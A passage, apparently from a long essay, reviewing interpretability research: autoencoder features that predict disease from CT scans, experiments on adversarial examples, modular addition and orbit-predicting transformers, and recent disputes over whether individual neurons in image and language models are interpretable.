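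A language model did most of the naming. For each feature, it compared 20 patients in whom the feature was strong with 20 in whom it was absent or nearly so, and described the difference in one sentence. To check the description, the researchers asked the model which of 40 new patients, presented in random order, fitted it. A description passed if at least 75% of the answers were right. Descriptions passed for 88.6% of the features from reports but only 52.5% of those from scans, for which the model had to rely on what radiologists had written.

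Some of the failures occurred because the reports did not consistently mention what the feature represented. For example, the language model could not name I76, a scan feature that predicted sepsis, but radiologists who looked at the images recognised badly swollen loops of bowel filled with fluid.

To confirm the associations, Holland and colleagues applied the same autoencoders, unchanged, to patients who had played no part in the search.

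| Where the patients came from | Patients | Associations that held up |
|---|---|---|
| The same hospital | 3,667 | 69.3% |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic (scans and reports only) | 6,085 | 54.7% |

A reliable association may still be of little use for understanding a disease. Cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, causes fluid to build up in the abdomen and also raises the risk of liver cancer, so the fluid predicts cancer without contributing to it. To account for confounders like cirrhosis, the researchers adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight relative to height, smoking and drinking, and for up to ten other concepts that predicted the same disease. Roughly, they predicted the strength of a feature from these variables, subtracted the prediction, and tested whether the remainder was still associated with the disease.

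Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained after the adjustment. The feature for abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 associations. A feature for cirrhosis kept six of its nine associations with liver diseases. This is what doctors would expect, which suggests that the adjustment does roughly what it should.

However, the adjustment depends on a judgement about which concepts to include. The researchers left out any concept whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or more, since it might be another version of that feature or one of its effects. They chose that threshold by inspection, and the results were sensitive to it. When they tested an enlarged spleen as a predictor of liver cancer, the rule left liver disease out of the adjustment and the association remained, but it weakened when they adjusted for cirrhosis.

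To find out what was new, an AI agent searched 342,647 papers for published markers of 21 of the diseases. The researchers reconstructed 411 of these markers in their own data. Models based on them had an average AUC of 0.749 on new patients, and adding ten of the concepts for each disease raised it to 0.774. The AUC rose from 0.673 to 0.706 for sepsis but did not improve for dementia. In new patients, 64.8% of the selected concepts' associations held up, compared with 41.2% for the ten strongest published markers of each disease.

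The gain is modest, and much of it came from familiar concepts. The concepts that helped predict one form of heart failure included an enlarged spleen, low blood counts and signs of blocked bile flow. Doctors know all of these, though the search had not found them among the published markers for that disease. As in the Alzheimer's study, the possible discovery is a link between known concepts.

### A pattern without a name

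I87, a feature of the CT scans, may be an exception. It was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other feature. Of these associations, 95% held up in new patients at the same hospital, 97% at the community hospital and 76% at Mayo Clinic. After adjustment, 52 associations remained, across all eleven groups of diseases.

Holland and colleagues masked small cubes in 15 patients' scans and measured how far the feature's activation fell, to see where in the body the pattern lies. The feature depended mainly on the liver, the spleen, the veins near them and the first part of the small intestine. It was most strongly correlated with previous gallbladder removal, but neither that nor several known liver conditions fully explained its associations. The researchers call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern" and suggest that the network may have learned a sign of disease that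 nobody has recognised.

If they are right, I87 is machine-unique knowledge. But nobody can yet show that it is new, because the pattern has no name to search for in the literature. I87 is associated with two-thirds of all the diseases, so it might also be a sign of general ill health that the adjustment missed. Everyone in the study had needed an abdominal scan, and some of the "future" diagnoses may have been illnesses that patients already had but doctors had not yet recorded.

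### Whether these tools explain the model or the world

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in other uses. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews large evaluations of autoencoders for detecting a given concept in a text and for making a language model write about one. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. One likely reason is that the autoencoder loses information when it reconstructs the activations. Asking for a topic in the prompt also steered a model towards that topic better than using an autoencoder did.

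Peng and colleagues argue that in all these tests, researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. They think autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that researchers don't already have in mind. For example, to learn what makes people click on news headlines, researchers trained an autoencoder on the headlines' representations, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did. An unreliable feature also does less harm in such a search, because once it has suggested a concept, people can label the headlines for that concept and test the hypothesis without the network.

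This account fits the Alzheimer's study, where the final test used only measured fragment lengths. But Peng and colleagues count a concept as "unknown" if the researcher did not know beforehand that it was the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar, such as surprise. Their successes therefore do not show that autoencoders can find concepts that people lack.

Posner and colleagues object more fundamentally that interpretability research "is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". A network can predict well without containing the mechanism behind the data. Besides the single-cell models, they cite networks that accurately predicted the paths of planets without having learned Newton's laws. They conclude that researchers should build models out of reusable mechanisms from the start instead of looking for mechanisms after training. This is still mainly a proposal, and the closest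 existing methods have worked mostly on artificial problems or on physical systems whose equations were already known.

The objection is right about the first two steps, because extracting and naming a feature gives information only about the network. It is weaker once researchers confirm the pattern without the network, as the mathematicians did by proof. I87 is a harder case because nobody can recognise it in a scan without the original network, so all of its replications used the same network and autoencoder. They show that the activation is associated with later illness at several hospitals, but not that it corresponds to one thing in the body.

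Researchers could look for a counterpart to I87 in a different network trained on CT scans. Baxter and Germani (2026) note in *Foundational values for foundation models* that agreement between independent models makes an explanation more credible. Even if researchers found a counterpart, it would be a predictor and not necessarily a cause. Holland and colleagues say that their surviving associations do not establish causes.

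### Successes and rediscoveries

The published cases do not show how often a search succeeds, which is also true of searches for hidden faults. Davis warned in 2021 that the history of AI includes remarkable successes on one task that nobody could repeat on another. Researchers have since applied similar methods to other fields, but none of the biological results has been confirmed as strongly as the knot result, which was proved.

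Most of what researchers recover is already known, partly because they deliberately use known results to test their methods. If the Stanford system had not linked cirrhosis to liver cancer, nobody would have trusted its other associations. But rediscoveries are weak evidence that the unfamiliar features are sound. Researchers can check a feature for cirrhosis against existing medical knowledge, but they have nothing comparable for I87. They also usually have a language model describe each feature in existing words, so a feature that no existing words fit may look like a failure of the method.

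## Experiments on networks where the right answer is known

Holland and colleagues could not tell whether I87 is a new sign of disease, because nobody knows everything that a network could learn from an abdominal scan. Researchers avoid this problem when they generate the data from a rule they chose, or alter existing data in a way they know. They can then compare what a network learned with that rule or alteration.

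### Photographs with the wrong labels

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that led Cameron Buckner to ask which learned patterns are artefacts. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks misclassify these images because they rely on real patterns that people cannot see.

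Take a classifier that separates cats (label y = +1) from dogs (y = −1). A feature f turns each image x into a number. It is useful if its sign tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

useful: the average of y × f(x) is above 0
robust: the average of y × f(x + δ), for the worst permitted δ, is above 0

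Suppose a feature for ear shape averages +0.9 for cats and −0.9 for dogs, and the permitted change can shift it by 0.1. Its worst-case average for cats is +0.8, so it is robust. A faint texture averages +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, but tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a shift of 0.5. Its worst-case average for cats is −0.2, so the adversary can turn it into evidence for the wrong animal. A feature like this texture, useful but easily reversed, is called non-robust.

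The researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and frogs. They trained an ordinary classifier, then picked a new class for every training photograph, changed the pixels slightly until the classifier gave that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. A person would see, for example, a picture of a dog labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

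| Training images | Accuracy on normal test images |
|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The result for shifted labels is the most striking, because every dog in that training set was labelled "frog". A network that had learned only from the visible animals would call normal dogs frogs and score close to zero. But to make the original classifier answer "frog", the researchers had to add a pattern that it uses to recognise frogs. The new network learned this pattern and could then recognise normal frogs, so the pattern must also occur in normal photographs.

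The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine the finding and published six comments. Two commenters were sceptical at first but reproduced the main result, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh found that visible features explain part of the result for random labels. Altering a picture towards "frog" can leave a faint trace of ordinary frog features, which a network can learn from. A simple classifier that could use only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the randomly labelled images. It scored 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the images with shifted labels, so visible features do not explain the result for those images.

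The other, Preetum Nakkiran, repeated the experiment with shifted labels under two limits on how much the pixels could change. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), the new network gave normal photographs the right label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3% of the time under one limit. Under the other limit, it gave the right label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time, so in that case it learned more from the visible animals than from the invisible patterns.

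Nakkiran also made alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same photographs. A network trained on the altered images labelled only 2.5% of normal photographs correctly. These alterations exploit a quirk of one network and contain nothing useful about frogs. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They claimed that fixing such quirks would not be enough to get rid of adversarial examples.

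Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both findings in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Networks trained on the usual altered images scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. Networks trained on images whose alterations exploited quirks scored 11.3% and 7.8%. The researchers could also tell the two kinds of image apart by applying random cropping, rotation and colour changes. Afterwards, 95% of the usual altered images still fooled the classifier as intended, while 86% of the images that exploited quirks went back to their original class.

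### What the invisible patterns might be

These experiments show that the patterns predict the label, but they don't show what the patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that they are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They made one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set by four methods. One was the usual training with labels. The others taught networks to match two versions of an image, fill in hidden parts of it, or remove noise from it. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could recognise the CIFAR-10 classes from each network's representations, compared with the same kind of network trained on normal images. Under the least favourable method, networks trained on robust features kept 79% of the accuracy, and those trained on non-robust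 features kept 31%.

The invisible patterns are therefore less widely useful than the visible ones. But recording a pattern too faint to see would do little to help a network fill in missing parts of a picture, and the pattern still predicts the label even if that network doesn't record it.

Superposition is another possible explanation. If a network stores many features in overlapping directions, an adversary can activate a "frog" direction without adding anything that looks like a frog. Suppose a hundred other features each overlap with that direction by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "frog" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the alterations in the mislabelled photographs combine features in this way, and that a new network can learn from them because each feature is useful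 by itself. If so, the invisible pattern could consist of familiar features that are hard to recognize because of how they are encoded.

In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made a network easier to fool. Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs paired with the right answers, reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately after adversarial training, an indirect sign that superposition had fallen there too. Nobody can yet change the superposition in a real network directly, so its role there is still uncertain.

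In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to determine what adversarial training removes. He gave a network of 20 neurons 100 features, 30 strong and 70 faint, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 faint ones. But he had made the faint features thirty times weaker, so it is not surprising that an attack could overwhelm them. Nobody has a full list of the features in real photographs, but *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that they include several non-robust kinds, including small patterns entangled with visible ones and accidents of how people assembled the collection. The test photographs in these experiments came from the same collections as the training photographs, so high accuracy on them cannot rule out such accidents.

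### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a more complete account of the small network that learned modular addition. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind today's language models, to add numbers on an imaginary clock with 113 hours. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

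By then the network had a general method, and it turned out to be based on rotation. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 means turning by 270 degrees and then by 150. The total is 420 degrees, one full turn plus 60, which points to 2. The network has no hand to turn, so it stores each number as a point on the circle. Measured from the centre of the clock, the cosine gives the point's height and the sine its distance to the right:

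9 o'clock: cos 270° = 0, sin 270° = −1
5 o'clock: cos 150° = −0.87, sin 150° = 0.5

Two formulas from school trigonometry combine the points for two angles x and y into the point for their sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

This is the point for 2 o'clock. The network still has to turn it into an answer, and does so by giving every possible answer, at angle z, a score:

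score = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z = cos(x + y − z)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when z points in the same direction as the sum. Here the answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.87 and 8 scores −1. On a clock with 113 hours, the answers next to the right one would score more than 0.998, so even a tiny error could put one of them ahead. The network therefore runs several clocks at different speeds and adds up the scores. If a second clock turns by 150 degrees per hour, the answers 1 and 3 score −0.87 on it and their totals fall to 0. The right answer scores 1 on both clocks, for a total of 2, and no other answer has a total above 1.

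Nanda and colleagues found the network's method by measuring how strongly its numbers repeat at each of 56 possible frequencies. The later layers used only five of them. Deleting those five reduced the network to guessing, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. The formula for the scores, applied at the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the loss on unseen pairs. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers could predict what would happen when they removed part of the network.

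Nobody had programmed the method, and the researchers described the repeating patterns as surprising.

Even here, researchers can mistake one method for another. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that some networks use the pizza algorithm, which adds the coordinates of the two points instead of combining the points by multiplication. For 9 and 5, this gives a point in the direction of 7, halfway between them, and a later layer can work out the answer because twice 7 is 14. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the formula for the clock method explains 81% of the variation in scores generated with the pizza method. A researcher who checked only for a good fit might therefore name the wrong algorithm. Which one a network learns depends on details of its design and training, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in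 Neural Networks* (2025).

### Multiplication in the wrong order

Networks that learned to multiply on the same clock looked much less orderly. Earlier researchers had found that they used all the frequencies, with no small set standing out, so multiplication seemed to require a different and messier method. Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the mess came from listing the numbers in their usual order.

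A clock with 7 hours shows why the order matters. Each number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 7:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Adding the exponents of 6 and 4, which are 3 and 4, gives 7. Because the remainders repeat every six steps, an exponent of 7 is equivalent to an exponent of 1. The product is therefore 3¹, or 3, which is also the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. Replacing each number with its exponent, which mathematicians call its discrete logarithm, turns multiplication into addition.

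When Nguyen put the 112 numbers in order of their exponents, four frequencies stood out. In that order, 496 of the network's 512 neurons responded almost entirely to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. He found the same mechanism in about 80% of networks he trained from different random starting weights.

The network's weights were the same in both analyses. Someone who had never heard of discrete logarithms could have studied the network for years and concluded that it was just a collection of special cases. So when researchers fail to find a rule in a network, they may lack the right mathematics. A network that used mathematics nobody had discovered yet would look just as messy to everyone.

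### Planets without Newton's law

Other networks give accurate answers without having learned the rule that produced their data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

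To find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they developed a test called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias means the way a learner tends to generalise from a few examples. Unlike the probes that read concepts from activations, this test uses only a model's behaviour:

1. Write down the state, which is everything that matters in a situation according to the rule. For orbits, it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
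2. Invent a small task in which the right answers depend only on the state.
3. Train the model briefly on some examples of the task, and record its answers for situations it has not seen.
4. Start again from the original model with another invented task, and repeat this many times.
5. Check whether situations in the same state get the same answers and situations in different states get different ones.

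A walker on a line with five positions illustrates the test. It starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay. "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a model that keeps track of the position should treat the two sequences alike in any new task that depends on it. The researchers ran the test on this example and on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. A perfect score is 1.

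| Transformer | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, after training | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, after training | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, without earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The trained transformer always predicted legal moves for the walker and did so about 90% of the time in Othello. But training on millions of Othello games did not help it treat identical boards alike in new tasks. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason when they trained models to draw the board. The drawings contained mistakes but often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The models seem to have kept little more information about the board than they needed to predict a legal move.

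For the planets, the researchers used 100 invented tasks and compared the transformer with a reference model that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise on a larger scale and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including these two:

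Newton: F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²
One sample: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
Another sample: F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The program recovered Newton's law from the reference model's predictions every time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, which needed each planet's mass to calculate the force but saw only positions. It could learn very little about the masses from these, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun and the simulation left out the pull between planets. The reference model received the masses directly. The strange formulas may also be what a search program produces when predictions follow no formula, rather than laws that the network uses. But the missing masses do not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance. The experiment is good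 evidence that the transformer had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse, and weaker evidence about what it had learned instead.

Posner and colleagues cite this experiment against looking for mechanisms after training. Their objection seems right for this transformer, but the network that learned modular addition did acquire a mechanism. The training tasks may explain the difference. The small network needed a general rule to answer new sums, whereas a network can continue an orbit without representing forces. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits decades before Newton explained those shapes.

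### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models that learn arithmetic from text appear to combine many simple rules, each of which only narrows down the answer. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined the neurons that matter most when such a model does sums, and found that many of them apply rules of this kind. For 47 + 36, one neuron might favour answers between 80 and 90, and another might favour answers that end in 3. Together they point to 83. Vafa and colleagues cite this work, and a similar analysis of a model trained on Othello, as evidence that models can rely on "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent rule.

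However, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites studies that found features like those of the modular-addition network in large language models doing arithmetic. The two descriptions may partly overlap. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 3 represents a position on a clock with ten hours, so a collection of partial rules could include a rough version of the clock method.

### Readable features in untrained networks

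In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then used an automated procedure to describe the features in words and score how well the descriptions fitted. The features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

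A likely reason is that text has plenty of structure before any network processes it. Even a network with random weights turns each word into its own pattern of activations, and an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only for the word "river". A person could name that feature correctly without finding out anything about what networks learn from training.

A readable feature is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the corresponding concept. Researchers need to compare it with features from an untrained network, or show that the trained network performs worse without it, as Nanda and colleagues did with their five frequencies. Researchers who use autoencoders to look for new concepts in scientific models need the same checks, because a striking feature may come from the data rather than from anything the model learned.

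### Which kinds of opacity the experiments demonstrate

These experiments demonstrate an awkward code more clearly than the other three reasons for opacity. Nguyen made the multiplication network readable just by reordering the numbers. The language models' arithmetic is the best example of a patchwork of special cases, and the orbit network may be another. The mislabelled photographs show that networks use predictive patterns that people cannot see, but those patterns could be unnamed regularities, mixtures of familiar features or shortcuts that work only on one collection of images.

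People learned no new concepts from these experiments, partly because researchers can check whether a network has learned a rule only if they already know the rule. The results are therefore little evidence that larger networks have no concepts that people lack.

Small networks are also an uncertain guide to large ones. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method in networks with more layers and on clocks of other sizes, so it wasn't an accident of one training run. But those networks had a single task with one exact rule, and the researchers could check every possible input. A language model represents a vast number of subjects with the same neurons. Many of those subjects have no exact rule, and nobody can test the model on every sentence. The clock shows that training can produce an exact algorithm that people can recover, but not how much of a large model works that way.

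## The dispute over whether individual neurons can be understood

The best-known example of an unreadable neuron in a real network comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that early interpretability researchers often studied. One of its neurons responded strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues saw no connection between the two and took the neuron as evidence of superposition, in which a network that is short of neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Examples like this led much of the field to stop studying neurons directly and train sparse autoencoders instead. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had since joined Goodfire, announced that he and his co-authors had misread the neuron.

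### A neuron for V shapes

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars have in common. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026) that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, suppress it.

The old reading came partly from how researchers checked what a neuron responds to. They had a program adjust the pixels of an artificial image until the neuron's activation was as high as possible. InceptionV1 had been trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, and the program tended to add whiskers and fur, which raised the activation a little further. People therefore saw an animal in the result. Cammarata's team constrained the program so that its images activated the network more as real photographs do, and also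 looked at what suppresses the neuron.

If he is right, the neuron's inputs seemed unrelated because researchers grouped them by the names of objects, when the neuron was responding to their outlines. Nobody had thought of that category, but it is easy to grasp once someone points it out. People could understand the neuron without changing the network, just as they could understand the multiplication network once Nguyen reordered the numbers.

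But a determined researcher can usually find something that any two things have in common. A cat's eyes and a car's headlights are both pairs of bright round spots, so "two bright spots" would have explained the original puzzle equally well. The flames and the fireboat support the V-shape explanation because they have no eyes. Such an explanation is credible to the extent that it predicts responses to images other than the ones that suggested it. Plain drawings of a V would be a simple further test.

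In the 2020 work's second example, a signal for cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car signal there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, reports that no later neuron retrieves it. According to Leiphone, he found that the supposed dog neurons detect things that face the camera and have two matching sides, as dogs and cars do in many photographs. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example.

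This removes two famous pieces of evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. Superposition can still happen, since Elhage and colleagues produced it in very small networks. Some neurons could be unreadable even without it. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a rotated code can also make neurons polysemantic.

### Neurons that spread by association

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one pattern and then extends to neighbouring ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had watched the neuron develop could explain why it detects both "iy" and "do it yourself", but someone who saw only those two patterns would call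 it polysemantic.

He considers this much less worrying than superposition, because each link in a chain of associations is a clue to the next. If a network packs features together simply because they do not interfere, almost any other arrangement would have been possible, so a researcher who knows one thing a neuron detects can infer almost nothing about the rest.

The chain is a different kind of explanation from the V shape, though, because everything that activates the cat-and-car neuron is supposed to share one property, while "iy" and "do it yourself" share only a history. Learning that history helps people understand the network but probably teaches them nothing about language. A long enough chain could also connect almost any two things. Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron for rapeseed flowers that comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flowery fields,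 and finally broccoli. Unless researchers limit the number of steps or observe them during training, no neuron could count as evidence against the hypothesis.

### The retrained image classifier

Early researchers found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with design changes introduced since 2014 to help deep layers learn. He kept the training photographs and model size the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

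This is good evidence that a network can do the job of InceptionV1 with readable neurons. It is weaker evidence about the original, because when Cammarata retrained the old design, its deep layers were still messy. He blames faults in the design, and says that even the least readable neurons had spread to reasonably related features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an even older image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The components accounted for more of the network's behaviour, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. Both results fit the idea that old designs were unusually hard to read, but they also show that not every network has readable neurons.

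To find out what a network does when it has too few neurons, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Superposition predicts that each of the ten would respond to a mix of unrelated features. According to Leiphone, all ten were interpretable and detected broader features than before. One "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

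The experiment may have been an easy test. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, superposition appeared only when each feature was rare. Almost every photograph contains curves somewhere, although not at every point, so superposition may not be useful in an early layer full of curve detectors.

### The audit of a language model

Neurons in language models had looked even harder to understand than those in image classifiers. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated neurons from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no idea of what it did. That same year, in a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

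Cammarata's new estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model. Its neurons can take strongly negative as well as strongly positive values, and he counts the two directions as separate "poles".

| What the neuron pole does | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

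Counting each neuron's two poles separately raises the figures somewhat. A neuron whose activation rises for one subject and falls for an unrelated one would count as two poles with one meaning each, although it would be polysemantic by the older standard.

Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers. They depend on what a person counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. They depend even more on how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, so lowering the threshold increases the number of things it appears to respond to. His tools can also make a neuron's activations seem unrelated when they aren't. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat" and reflected a prediction of that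 word, but the tool analyzed only the preceding text. In smaller samples that he examined closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons did not respond to arbitrary mixtures of things.

The 2–4% of neurons that nobody understands may be the most interesting ones for anyone hoping to learn from a network. In 2020, the cat-and-car neuron would have been among them. Some of these neurons may have no coherent meaning, and others may be understandable with a better tool, but a few could be tracking something people have no category for.

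### What happens when researchers silence neurons

Cammarata's essay relies largely on his own judgement of many examples. On 10 November he and four colleagues at Goodfire published measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Most of its neurons are in groups called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few experts to use for each token (a word or part of a word).

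To test how many of these neurons matter at any one moment, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for each token. The model's loss in predicting the next token rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the weak activations carry little of the information, so researchers can probably concentrate on the strong ones rather than explain thousands of faint responses with no obvious theme.

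An earlier paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, supported the same view. It found that a model's processing can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The team used this result to trace circuits, the chains of neurons that produce a particular output, without first training a second network.

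Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier parts of the model caused it and how later parts used the neuron's output, then grouped similar activations into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

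### Scoring the descriptions

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. In one of several tests of these descriptions by Tigges and colleagues, a language model used them to judge whether a neuron would be active in a given passage. It distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, for example, a vague description such as "places in the American West" would also do well, because few random passages mention that region. Using passages about Utah for comparison would be a harder test and would show whether the description is precise.

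Another test measured whether a description could replace the neuron. The researchers silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and had a second model guess the neuron's activation for each token from the description alone. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, using these guesses in place of the real activations restored 73% of the prediction quality that could be recovered. This test is more demanding because the guesses must match both how strongly the neuron responds and to which word.

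The agents could also use a description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to do that. The V-shape reading needs the same kind of evidence, from inputs that did not suggest the idea in the first place. But this test covers only a neuron's strongest activations, and a description may be right about those and wrong about the milder ones that make up most of its activity.

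### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can have one clear effect even when the inputs that activate it look muddled. On 23 November two researchers at Anthropic published a study of such effects. Their main example, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a neuron that helps the model produce the name "John". It does so for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John.

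Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain why the output is easier to pin down. A transformer passes information between its layers in a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Each neuron changes it in a fixed pattern, and only the strength and sign of the change vary. With a made-up neuron and a stream of three numbers:

fixed pattern = (2, −1, 0)
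activation of 3: adds (6, −3, 0)
activation of −1: adds (−2, 1, 0)

Interpreting the fixed pattern therefore reveals a good deal about what the neuron can do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them, which answers an old worry that each layer might represent concepts in its own way.

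Researchers also examined the objection that facts are spread over many neurons. They found that this was true, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so people could still make sense of them.

The disagreement over neurons is therefore partly about what to count. The John neuron is polysemantic by the 2020 standard, because password-cracking and the Gospels are unrelated, but it has one function by Shone and Dunlap's standard. Their standard is better for predicting what the model will write next but less helpful for explaining why the neuron was active, which also requires tracing the earlier neurons. Because their standard includes the words "at once", a neuron that contributes one concept at one time and an unrelated concept at another would also pass.

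### More neurons in larger models

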